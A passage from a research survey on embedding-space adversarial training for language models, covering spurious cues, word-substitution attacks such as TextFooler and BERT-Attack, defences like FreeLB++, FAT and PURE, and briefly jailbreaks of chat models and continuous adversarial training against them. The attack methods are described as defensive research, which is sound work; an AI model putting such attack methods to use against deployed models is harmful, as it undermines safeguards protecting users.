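These methods limit perturbations with the same norms as the image experiments. Miyato and colleagues and FreeLB limit the perturbation's Euclidean length, the limit under which image models most consistently relied more on backgrounds. SMART and ALUM limit each number in the perturbation separately, which gave mixed results on images.

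The radii are less comparable, because the radii used for text are usually small enough to raise ordinary accuracy instead of lowering it. In the regression formula, every term that the attack adds is multiplied by $\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^2$, so the incentive to use spurious features shrinks with the radius. At the radius of 0.00001 used in SMART and ALUM, this incentive is probably very weak. But by the same logic, such a small radius would do little to remove a brittle cue.

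Embeddings also differ from pixels because the model learns them. In the theory, a spurious feature has a fixed size, but a language model can enlarge the feature by moving the vectors of the relevant words, as it can with "good" and "bad".

### ALUM on challenge sets

Liu and colleagues tested ALUM, their adversarial pretraining method, on three datasets designed to be hard for models: ANLI, Adversarial SQuAD and HellaSwag. They also tested BERT+, the control model that received extra ordinary pretraining instead. ANLI is a set of inference questions, and Adversarial SQuAD adds to each passage a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. In the AddOneSent version, this sentence doesn't depend on the model, while AddSent tries several and keeps the one that misleads the model most.

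| Test set | BERT | BERT+ | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (test accuracy) | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddOneSent (F1) | 64.8 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| HellaSwag (development accuracy) | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

ALUM scored 2.3 to 4.2 points higher than the control, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. Because all the models used ordinary fine-tuning, the difference must come from pretraining.

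Liu and colleagues also report results for RoBERTa-large. On the ANLI test set, ALUM scored 57.0%, compared with 49.7% for plain RoBERTa, but the baseline comes from an earlier paper and there is no control for longer training. On the development set, ALUM led by 4.0 points. The reported RoBERTa figures for Adversarial SQuAD can't be right, because the exact-match score is higher than the F1 score, and every exact match also earns full marks on F1.

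According to *Mind the instructions* (2023), ANLI's creators trained models on existing datasets, asked people to write examples that those models got wrong, and repeated the process with better models. These examples can fool a model with a misleading cue, but also with unfamiliar facts or difficult reasoning, so ANLI doesn't isolate a spurious cue. A higher score may simply mean that the model is better at inference.

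The training data makes this more likely. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on ANLI's training examples, together with SNLI, MNLI and a fact-checking dataset, so the models had already seen many examples of the same kind. ALUM's lead over the control also shrank as ANLI's rounds got harder, from 3.6 points to 2.2 and then 1.3.

Adversarial SQuAD comes closer to testing a single shortcut, because a model that looks for the sentence most similar to the question will often choose the added sentence. ALUM beat the control by 1.2 points on ordinary SQuAD and by 4.2 on AddSent. The control's score fell by 33.4 points between the two sets, and ALUM's fell by 30.4. This suggests that adversarial pretraining made the model rely somewhat less on the similarity between question and sentence, though most of the weakness remained.

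### Direct tests

To test this directly, one could fine-tune the same model with and without embedding perturbations and compare the two versions on examples where a known cue predicts the wrong label. The test could use HANS, PAWS, pairs of texts that differ only in what determines the label, or the group of examples on which the model does worst. Liu and colleagues report no such test for ALUM. A limited search found no test of embedding-space adversarial training on HANS, although some may exist.

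Such a test would also need to control for training length. In earlier work, BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS. Tu and colleagues got 62.5% with the same kind of model by fine-tuning for up to 20 passes over the data instead of the usual three or four. A method that trains for longer could therefore gain almost nine points even if its perturbations didn't reduce reliance on the cue. The variation between random seeds is also unclear, since their paper gives the standard deviation for this result as 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another.

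### Counterexamples in the training data

Perturbing word embeddings can't give a model evidence against a spurious cue. If a sentence pair has high word overlap and the label "entailment", its perturbed version has slightly different vectors and the same label, so it supports the word-overlap rule as much as the original does. To learn that high overlap doesn't always mean entailment, the model needs pairs with high overlap and a different label.

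Tu and colleagues found that a few such counterexamples matter a great deal. They counted 727 pairs in MNLI where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, probably by a stricter rule. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those with the highest overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did no better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference.

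Training on several tasks together can help a model make better use of the counterexamples it has. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP together with inference datasets, its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then removed 228 of the about 364,000 QQP training pairs, choosing pairs whose sentences share all their words but have different meanings. Accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Most of the gain from the other tasks thus depended on those 228 counterexamples.

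The same approach raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 62.5% to 68.2%, but RoBERTa-base's fell from 74.1% to 72.8%. BERT's gain came almost entirely from one of the three types of HANS pair, where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. On pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise, it rose only from 52.7% to 53.1%. Of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI, 85% are of the type that improved, so the model apparently learned little beyond what the data contained.

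This approach doesn't need a list of cues, but the counterexamples must already be in the data. Someone who knows the cue can add more. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on HANS, and all of them soon reached 100% accuracy, probably because the pairs come from a handful of templates. The models struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with the same number of examples (11,990). PAWS sentences are more complex and average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS. So even someone who knows the cue can't easily tell in advance how many counterexamples a model will need.

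### Generating the counterexamples

Language models can now write counterexamples, although someone still has to decide which cues to target. In Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, the list includes single words, pairs of adjacent words, sentence length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. For each feature $x$ and label $l$, they measure how far the labels depart from an even split:

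$$z(x,l)=\frac{\hat p(l\mid x)-\tfrac13}{\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples with feature $x$, and $\hat p(l\mid x)$ is the share of them with label $l$. For the words "nobody is" and the label "contradiction" in SNLI, the score is about 60. If the labels were independent of the words, a score above 3 would be very rare.

The method generates new examples with GPT-2 and rejects those that would strengthen the most biased features. After ordinary fine-tuning on SNLI, the generator reproduced these biases so closely that the filter rejected about 85% of its output. Wu, Gardner and colleagues therefore also trained the generator to avoid these biases.

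SNLI-hard leaves out the SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only model gets right. BERT-base scored 80.3% on it after training on the original data and 81.8% when the filtered examples were added, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI stayed at about 90.5%. Filtering the original data as well raised the score on SNLI-hard to 82.8% but lowered the ordinary score to 88.1%. On HANS, the gain was up to 13.3 points.

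Román Jaimes finds the cues automatically. He gives each pair of adjacent words $w$ and label $l$ the score

$$\log\big(\mathrm{count}(w,l)\big)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}$$

which is high for pairs that are both common and strongly linked to one label. The logarithm of the count prevents frequent but uninformative pairs like "in the" from dominating the list. The method then works as follows:

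1. Take the 20 highest-scoring word pairs for the training data and sample SNLI examples whose hypotheses contain them.
2. Have GPT-5 mini edit each premise as little as possible so that the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same.
3. Keep the edited example only if GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both approve it.
4. Fine-tune the model for three passes on the 14,631 original examples, their 14,631 edited versions and 29,262 other SNLI examples. Draw the last group afresh for each pass.

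Each cue now appears equally often with its old label and a new one. After this training, ELECTRA-Small got both members of a test pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%, and its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. Without the 29,262 extra examples, it did equally well on the test pairs, but its SNLI accuracy fell to 84.1%.

However, there were only 468 test pairs, and they came from the same pipeline as the training pairs. The edits turn entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral examples into either, so no edited example is labelled "neutral". A model that learned to recognise edited premises could therefore use them as a new spurious cue to rule out one of the three labels. Román Jaimes reports no test on independently written data, such as HANS, that could exclude this possibility.

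The method doesn't require anyone to name the words in advance, but it assumes the cue is a pair of adjacent words in the hypothesis. It can't detect a cue like word overlap, which depends on both sentences.

### Down-weighting suspicious words

Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, use existing data and need even less information. They count how often each word occurs with each label and give less weight in training to examples containing words that occur mostly with one label. In LCQMC, a Chinese dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same, the word for "handy" occurs in 35 training examples, and 33 of them have the label "match". They call a word biased if it occurs in at least three examples and at least 80% of them have the same label. In LCQMC, 27% of the distinct words are biased, and 41% of the training examples contain at least one.

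Models learned the examples with biased words faster than the others. Du and colleagues report that down-weighting those examples improves results on adversarial data and keeps ordinary accuracy high. But counts alone can't distinguish a spurious word from a genuine one. In film reviews, "excellent" would also be a biased word, even though a sentiment classifier should use it.

The study also shows that one shortcut can hide another, so testing a single cue can underestimate how much a model relies on it. On a test set called OPPO, words linked to "no match" didn't seem to push the models towards that answer. Du and colleagues suspected that word overlap was interfering, because models tend to answer "match" when two questions share most of their words. They then looked only at pairs that differed by very few edits, so overlap was always high. In these pairs, when a word linked to "no match"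 had the strongest influence on the prediction, the models gave that answer more often than they did for such words in general.

### Keeping words near their old neighbours

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies how a model's representation of a word changes during fine-tuning, without needing a list of cues or counterexamples. This representation is the output of the last layer when the model reads the word alone, so it differs from the input embeddings that adversarial training perturbs.

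They filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. In Jigsaw, a set of online comments, they did the same with "people" and the label "toxic". Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed", because the model had come to represent "movie" as a negative word.

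Chew and colleagues measure the drift by taking a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and comparing how positive they are according to a reference model. The drift score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. For "film", which they hadn't linked to either label, it was 0.03 in both cases.

Their remedy limits how far fine-tuning can move the model from its pretrained state. They tried four versions:

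- freezing the pretrained model and training only the output layer
- penalising the change in each token's representation
- penalising the squared change in the model's weights
- freezing the model and training a short series of extra input vectors (prompt tuning)

The table shows accuracy on test data with the same correlations as the training data ("biased") and on unfiltered examples that contain the spurious words ("robust"). Each figure is the mean of three RoBERTa-base runs.

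| Training | Amazon, biased | Amazon, robust | Jigsaw, biased | Jigsaw, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Frozen model | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Penalty on representations | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Penalty on weights | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

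Ordinary fine-tuning did little better than guessing when the cue no longer predicted the label. The penalty on the weights recovered most of the lost performance on both datasets, but it lowered performance by 0.4 points on biased Amazon reviews and 1.7 points on biased Jigsaw comments.

The correlations in this experiment were perfect and artificial, which makes the problem unusually severe. Chew and colleagues found the same drift with correlations of 80% and 90%, and for some words in unaltered datasets. In SST-2, for example, 92% of the training texts with "Spielberg" are positive, and after fine-tuning his name had neighbours like "exquisite" and "remarkable". But the accuracy figures cover only the artificial cues. The remedy also assumes that the pretrained model is free of the spurious association. It's unclear whether the remedy would help with word overlap, since that cue isn't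 tied to any single word.

Embedding-space adversarial training doesn't limit the drift in this way. It could even increase the drift, because making "movie" look more clearly negative would lower the adversarial loss. Neither Chew and colleagues nor Miyato and colleagues tested this. SMART's proximal term may slow the drift, but its reference point moves with the model, so "movie" could still end up among the negative words.

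## Does it protect against attacks made of real words?

Two of the main comparisons disagree. Altinisik and colleagues found that embedding-space adversarial training protected BERT less than the other defences they tested, and sometimes made it easier to attack. A year earlier, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, found that a variant of FreeLB protected BERT better than almost every other defence. Later experiments suggest that the result depends on the attack, the size of the perturbations and the length of training.

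### Seven defences against four attacks

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and on MR, once in the ordinary way and once with each of seven defences:

- Three use word-level adversarial training: A2T, A2T with BERT's suggestions, and BERT-Attack.
- Two add altered texts before training starts, without searching for harmful changes. Back-translation translates each text into another language and back, and SSMBA hides some words and lets a language model fill the gaps.
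- Two perturb the embeddings: PGD, which raises the loss on the correct label, and a form of virtual adversarial training.

They then ran four word-substitution attacks: TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. BAE hides words and uses BERT to generate alternatives. PSO takes substitutes from a dictionary of basic units of meaning and improves many candidate texts at once.

The table shows the attack success rate on IMDB, in percent.

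| Attack | Plain BERT | A2T with BERT's suggestions | Back-translation | PGD | Virtual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.6 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| A2T | 59.5 | 43.7 | 36.4 | 43.0 | 56.9 |
| BAE | 68.8 | 52.5 | 41.4 | 61.0 | 66.5 |
| PSO | 46.4 | 35.4 | 42.8 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Average | 63.8 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 66.2 | 71.4 |

On average, both embedding methods left the model more vulnerable than plain fine-tuning did. A2T with BERT's suggestions was the best word-level method. Back-translation did even better on IMDB, although Altinisik and colleagues call the word-level methods the most effective. They think back-translation worked well on IMDB because long reviews give more varied translations.

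The averages combine attacks with very different results. PGD training made TextFooler and PSO more successful but A2T and BAE less so. On MR, it was the best defence against A2T, which succeeded 20.9% of the time, compared with 33.8% against plain BERT and 26.5% to 30.8% against the word-level methods. The MR averages were also much closer together, at 62.0% for plain BERT, 60.5% and 61.5% for the embedding methods, and 56.1% to 57.2% for the word-level methods.

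Altinisik and colleagues attribute the success of word-level training to its similarity to the attacks, which also replace words. But on both datasets, a model trained on A2T's own substitutions resisted A2T less well than the PGD model did. This may be because A2T, unlike TextFooler, uses the size of the gradient to choose words. Embedding-space training reduces the gradient, so A2T may choose worse words. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

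### Accuracy on new reviews

The ranking was almost the reverse for clean accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues tested each model on the dataset it had trained on and on Yelp, a set of business reviews.

| Training | IMDB, tested on IMDB | IMDB, tested on Yelp | MR, tested on MR | MR, tested on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 93.49 | 91.24 | 85.27 | 87.06 |
| Back-translation | 93.44 | 91.50 | 84.96 | 87.77 |
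| A2T | 92.59 | 89.97 | 83.58 | 83.62 |
| A2T with BERT's suggestions | 92.70 | 89.15 | 83.90 | 81.79 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 90.04 | 84.61 | 80.41 |
| PGD | 93.80 | 92.11 | 86.59 | 88.16 |
| Virtual | 93.24 | 92.09 | 86.49 | 81.80 |

In every column, PGD had the highest accuracy and all three word-level methods scored below plain BERT. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that word substitutions sometimes change a text's meaning, so the model trains on wrong labels. They believed they were the first to report that embedding perturbations improve a language model's accuracy, but Miyato and colleagues had reported this in 2016.

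The gain doesn't always carry over to new kinds of text. Training on MR with the virtual method raised accuracy on MR by 1.2 points but lowered it on Yelp by 5.3.

To explain the better accuracy, Altinisik and colleagues looked at individual neurons, the units inside the network. They trained BERT to label parts of speech, such as adjectives and adverbs, and found the neurons most associated with each. They then checked whether the words that most strongly activated those neurons belonged to the expected class. Across all eight classes they list, 46% of the words did in plain BERT, 53% with the virtual method and 66% with PGD. They conclude that the training produces more specialised neurons. The link to accuracy is weak because the neurons were identified on a different task. Also, a simple model that used only the ten top-ranked neurons scored 34.2% for plain BERT, 35.3% for PGD and 38.6%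 for the virtual method, although PGD was more accurate than the virtual method on reviews.

### FreeLB++: removing the limit

Earlier papers had tested their defences against different attacks, with different limits on what an attack could change, so Li and colleagues set common rules. An attack could try at most 50 substitutes per word, and the altered text had to score at least 0.84 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. It could change up to 30% of the words in AG News, a set of short news texts, but only 10% in the longer IMDB reviews. Its total queries to the model were capped at 50 times the number of words in the text.

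Three attacks, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, were run on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. TextBugger combines word substitutions with small spelling changes. The defences could not use the attacks' synonym lists.

FreeLB++ differs from FreeLB in two ways. It never projects the perturbation back inside a radius, and it takes more gradient steps: apparently 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. (The paper calls these numbers the "step size", but its other results show that they are numbers of steps.) Each step has length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps the perturbation satisfies

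$$\|\delta_t\|\le\|\delta_0\|+t\alpha$$

If each step has length 0.1 and the initial perturbation is negligible, the perturbation can reach a length of 0.3 after three steps and 3 after thirty. It will be shorter if the steps point in different directions.

The table shows accuracy in percent, with AG News before the slash and IMDB after it. "Attacked texts added" means the training data includes texts altered in advance by an attack. SAFER and RanMASK average the model's predictions over randomly altered copies of each text.

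| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 94.5 / 92.1 | 19.1 / 10.3 | 23.5 / 5.3 | 27.2 / 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4 / 91.9 | 38.6 / 19.0 | 43.3 / 16.1 | 42.9 / 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 / 93.2 | 24.8 / 26.0 | 26.7 / 18.9 | 39.4 / 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 / 93.0 | 31.6 / 29.4 | 32.9 / 22.9 | 43.9 / 21.7 |
| SAFER | 94.3 / 91.5 | 31.8 / 39.5 | 41.2 / 40.0 | 39.3 / 38.5 |
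| RanMASK | 91.7 / 92.3 | 37.9 / 22.0 | 45.0 / 18.0 | 49.5 / 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 93.2 | 51.5 / 45.3 | 55.9 / 42.9 | 41.8 / 39.9 |

FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy under TextFooler and TextBugger on both datasets, and it also improved clean accuracy. But six other defences, including ordinary FreeLB, did better against BERT-Attack on AG News. On IMDB, FreeLB++ beat SAFER against BERT-Attack by 1.4 points, a gap that could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 texts.

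High accuracy under attack can be misleading, because some word substitutions change the correct answer, and a model that keeps its original answer still counts as robust in these tests.

### Is the radius the reason?

The obvious explanation for the disagreement is that Altinisik and colleagues used perturbations that were too small. They report an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.003 and three gradient steps. Zhu and colleagues used radii of 0.15 to 0.6 with FreeLB, which are 50 to 200 times as large.

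Li and colleagues varied the radius directly, apparently on AG News. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Radius | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| No limit | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

PGD training at a radius of 0.01 gave little protection compared with plain BERT, which scored 19.1% and 27.2%. Increasing the radius to 0.1 doubled accuracy under TextFooler, but against BERT-Attack, FreeLB did best at the smallest radius. The last two rows are identical because the perturbations never grew longer than 1.

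The number of steps also affected accuracy. Clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB, both without a radius. Li and colleagues suggest that more steps help by covering more of the embedding space, until the perturbed texts become too unlike real ones.

These results would explain why a radius of 0.003 gives no protection, but not why it does harm. Such a small perturbation barely changes the loss, so the training should be close to ordinary training on two copies of each text. The attack success rates should then be close to those of plain BERT, but TextFooler's rose by 14 points on IMDB and A2T's fell by almost 17. Altinisik and colleagues report one figure per model, so some of these differences could be variation between training runs.

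The radius may also have been larger than it appears. Although Altinisik and colleagues give it as an $\ell_2$ norm, they describe their algorithm as clipping the perturbation to within $\pm\varepsilon$. If the limit of 0.003 applied to each number separately, a text of 100 tokens with 768 numbers each could receive a perturbation of length

$$0.003\times\sqrt{100\times768}\approx0.83$$

which is more than any of FreeLB's radii. The small radius is therefore a plausible explanation, but not an established one. A direct test would repeat the experiment with several radii and seeds and keep everything else the same.

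### What else differed

TextFooler is the only attack that both studies used, and even its results aren't comparable between them. On IMDB, it succeeded against plain BERT 88.8% of the time in Li and colleagues' benchmark and 80.6% in the other study. The higher rate is surprising, since Li and colleagues allowed it to change only a tenth of the words.

The two studies also used different word-level defences. Altinisik and colleagues generated altered texts throughout training, so the attack adapted to the model. The benchmark used altered texts from an attack run before training, which raised accuracy on IMDB under BERT-Attack only from 5.8% to 7.4%. Neither study compares FreeLB++ with word-level training in which the attack adapts to the model.

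The models may also differ. Altinisik and colleagues say they used "BERT-small", but their plain model scored 93.49% on IMDB, higher than Li and colleagues' BERT, which scored 92.1%. "BERT-small" may mean BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions.

Synonym lists can change the ranking of defences. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker's own list to SAFER, DNE and ASCC, which all rely on synonyms, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was much higher:

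| Defence | Own synonym list | Attacker's list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 |

The lists already overlapped considerably. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words, the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. FreeLB++ needs no list, which helps in practice because a defender can't know which words an attacker will choose.

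A defence can also score well by making the attack's search harder. Most of these attacks try replacements and keep those that lower the probability of the correct label. If a defence combines many predictions by majority vote, the reported probability stays near 1 until the vote changes, which gives the search little information about which replacements help. Switching SAFER from averaging to voting raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues therefore used averaging in their main comparison.

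FreeLB++ doesn't always work as well as it did in the benchmark. In the *SemRoDe* experiments on MR, it was only slightly better than ordinary training.

### Longer training with a single step

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, argue that earlier tests stopped training too soon. Clean accuracy levels off after a few passes over the data, but robustness keeps improving. Their method, FAT, makes longer training practical by taking one gradient step per text instead of several.

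On 1,000 IMDB texts, they compared the perturbations that one step and several steps produced. More than 90% of the numbers had the same sign, where chance would give 50%. Perturbations of the same text in successive passes agreed on 77% to 97% of signs. FAT therefore works as follows:

1. Start with small random numbers that have the same signs as the text's perturbation in the previous pass.
2. Compute the gradient and move a distance of 0.2 along it.
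3. Update the weights using only the perturbed text.

Each FAT update takes two backward passes, while each update of five-step PGD takes six, so 30 epochs of FAT need as many backward passes as 10 epochs of PGD.

The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on 800 texts per dataset. Flooding-X is a defence that stops the training loss from falling to zero and uses no perturbation.

| Dataset | Plain | PGD | Flooding-X | FAT, 10 passes | FAT, 30 passes |
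|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5 | 26.3 | 40.5 | 37.8 | 70.8 |
| AG News | 20.5 | 37.2 | 42.4 | 37.1 | 62.3 |
| QNLI | 5.3 | 28.1 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 48.3 |
| DBpedia | 19.0 | 66.5 | 28.6 | not reported | 92.0 |

After ten passes, FAT was no better than PGD on AG News and only slightly better on QNLI. Most of its advantage came from the next twenty passes. On IMDB, PGD reached about the same accuracy as FAT after thirty passes but took about three times as long. Taking the initial signs from the previous pass, instead of starting randomly, added 1.2 to 3.5 points.

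This suggests another reason for the poor results of Altinisik and colleagues, who trained for only four passes. It also shows that a very large radius isn't necessary, since FAT's step of 0.2 is within the range Zhu and colleagues used for FreeLB. Yang and colleagues report that results changed little for steps between 0.1 and 0.4.

But the comparison doesn't include a model given thirty passes of ordinary fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues found that longer ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy on HANS, and it might also improve resistance to attacks. Yang and colleagues also copied most of the baseline figures for BERT on IMDB, AG News and QNLI from the earlier paper on Flooding-X. On RoBERTa, where they don't mark any figures as copied, FAT's lead was smaller. It scored 74.4% under TextFooler on IMDB, compared with 66.8% for TAVAT, Li and Qiu's method, which gives each token its own limit.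 ASCC, which had a synonym list, scored 51.9%.

FAT also helped against GBDA, an attack that has access to the model's gradients. Accuracy under this attack was 46.8% on IMDB and 26.5% on AG News, compared with 0.4% on both for plain BERT. FAT did much worse against MAYA, an attack that can rephrase whole sentences as well as replace words. Accuracy on IMDB fell to 8.8% with FAT, compared with 9.3% with Flooding-X and 4.3% with plain fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, since embedding perturbations can't represent most rephrasings.

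### PURE: protection without adversarial examples

Wang, Xiao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense* (2025), improve robustness without perturbing anything during training. Their method, PURE, changes how the model combines its tokens before it predicts a label. Let $X$ be the table of token representations from the last layer, with one row per token. PURE finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for the largest share of the table's total squared length and removes it from every row:

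$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

Suppose two tokens have the representations (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dominant direction is (1, 0), so PURE removes it and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes what the tokens share and keeps their differences. PURE then mixes information between the tokens using a form of attention with no trainable weights, and averages the results. The model adapts to these changes during ordinary fine-tuning.

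Wang and colleagues argue that attacks exploit dominant directions, so spreading information more evenly should make the model harder to fool. They attacked the whole test set of each dataset. The table shows BERT-base's clean accuracy, then its accuracy under TextFooler. In SUBJ, the model judges whether a sentence is subjective, and in SICK, whether one sentence entails another. CR contains customer reviews.

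| Dataset | Plain | PGD | FreeLB | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.1 / 6.3 | 91.2 / 12.6 | 92.2 / 10.8 | 90.9 / 30.4 |
| MR | 85.6 / 5.4 | 85.2 / 11.4 | 86.3 / 7.3 | 85.6 / 25.9 |
| SUBJ | 97.4 / 25.3 | 97.2 / 46.9 | 97.5 / 44.4 | 96.8 / 67.9 |
| CR | 92.3 / 4.0 | 91.8 / 14.6 | 92.8 / 11.7 | 88.8 / 37.2 |
| MRPC | 84.4 / 2.3 | 84.1 / 9.9 | 85.5 / 11.5 | 82.2 / 17.2 |
| SICK | 86.9 / 20.8 | 86.2 / 37.2 | 88.8 / 28.1 | 84.3 / 38.7 |

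PGD and FreeLB improved accuracy under attack on every dataset, but it usually remained too low to be useful in practice. On MR, PGD lowered TextFooler's success rate from 93.8% to 86.7%, whereas Altinisik and colleagues had found an increase from 82.1% to 87.8%. So the harm they observed doesn't appear to be a general effect of embedding-space training on short film reviews.

PURE had the highest accuracy under TextFooler on five of the six datasets. On MRPC, DNE did better, at 22.0%, although its clean accuracy was only 73.0%. On SICK, PURE led PGD by only 1.5 points under TextFooler, and PGD did slightly better under PWWS. FreeLB had better clean accuracy than PURE on all six datasets. The comparison leaves out FreeLB++, so it doesn't show that PURE beats the strongest version of embedding-space training.

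On MRPC, PURE took 1.2 times as long to train as the plain model, compared with 2.6 times for FreeLB and 3.3 times for PGD. Wang and colleagues also compared PURE on SST-2 with word-level training, which added up to four attacked copies of every training text. As more copies were added, robustness improved at first and then levelled off below PURE's.

PURE's protection depends on how it finds the dominant direction as well as on removing it. To save time, the method finds that direction with a randomised approximate algorithm. When Wang and colleagues used the exact calculation instead, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, where plain BERT scored 2.3%. Clean accuracy on MRPC also fell, from 82.2% to 75.8%. They suggest that the randomness regularises the model and makes its behaviour harder for an attacker to predict. If the predictions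 vary from one query to the next, the attack may simply be searching with unreliable information, much as it does against majority voting.

PURE was less effective on Qwen2.5, a model trained to generate text. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1%, but made no difference against PWWS. Removing three raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%. Removing five brought almost no further improvement and lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%.

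### FreeLB as a baseline in 2026

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (June 2026) tests FreeLB on LLaMA-3-8B, a model with about 70 times as many weights as BERT-base. The paper uses LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. Its own defence combines three models. One rejects inputs when its prediction is too uncertain, another is trained to indicate when its prediction is uncertain, and the third uses PURE. A small network selects which model to rely on for each input.

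The four datasets cover fact-checking (FEVER), questions that require several facts (HotpotQA), common sense (CSQA) and social situations (SIQA). The attacks replace words or change their spelling. Each cell shows accuracy on the unaltered text, followed by accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | FreeLB | PURE alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8 / 24.5 | 76.3 / 67.3 | 81.7 / 76.3 |
| HotpotQA | 44.0 / 51.0 | 46.8 / 43.8 | 79.3 / 76.3 |
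| CSQA | 68.1 / 48.0 | 74.1 / 22.1 | 78.6 / 70.5 |
| SIQA | 52.6 / 40.6 | 82.1 / 65.0 | 80.0 / 75.5 |

FreeLB improved clean accuracy on all four datasets. Under attack, it helped greatly on FEVER and SIQA but did worse than no defence on HotpotQA and CSQA. The paper attributes this inconsistency to the fact that FreeLB trains on continuous perturbations, while the attacks change tokens. The perturbation radii may also be unsuitable, because they come from the original FreeLB experiments, and a radius that is large for one model's embeddings can be small for another's.

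When the network chose one model per input, the hybrid was 79.9% to 94.1% accurate on the attacked inputs it answered, but it refused to answer 81% to 97% of attacked inputs. On SIQA, it refused so many that it answered only about 3% of all attacked questions correctly, compared with 65% for FreeLB. Refusal is useful for blocking attackers, but it is a poor result if the altered question still has a clear answer.

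The paper's figures also need checking. The undefended model scored higher on HotpotQA under attack than without an attack. For models that never refuse, accuracy under attack and the attack success rate should add up to 100% by the paper's own definitions, but they total 111% for the undefended model on CSQA and 110% for FreeLB on FEVER. Several refusal rates are still marked "TBC". Until these problems are resolved, the results are weak evidence about how well FreeLB protects larger models.

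## Does the approach carry over to large chat models?

A classifier picks one of a few labels, while a chat model writes its answer token by token. Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests however they are worded, but some users find wordings, called jailbreaks, that still get an answer.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) adapted embedding perturbations to this goal. Its method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses perturbations that make one particular harmful answer more likely, whereas those used for a classifier make the correct answer less likely.

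### The training objective

Each training example has a harmful prompt with embeddings $X$, a harmful answer $\hat y$, and a refusal $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The perturbation is

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token } i}\ \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta)$$

where $f_\theta$ now gives the probability of a whole answer. The search takes ten gradient steps, much like PGD. Every token has its own radius, whereas Miyato and colleagues used a single radius for the whole text. The model then trains on

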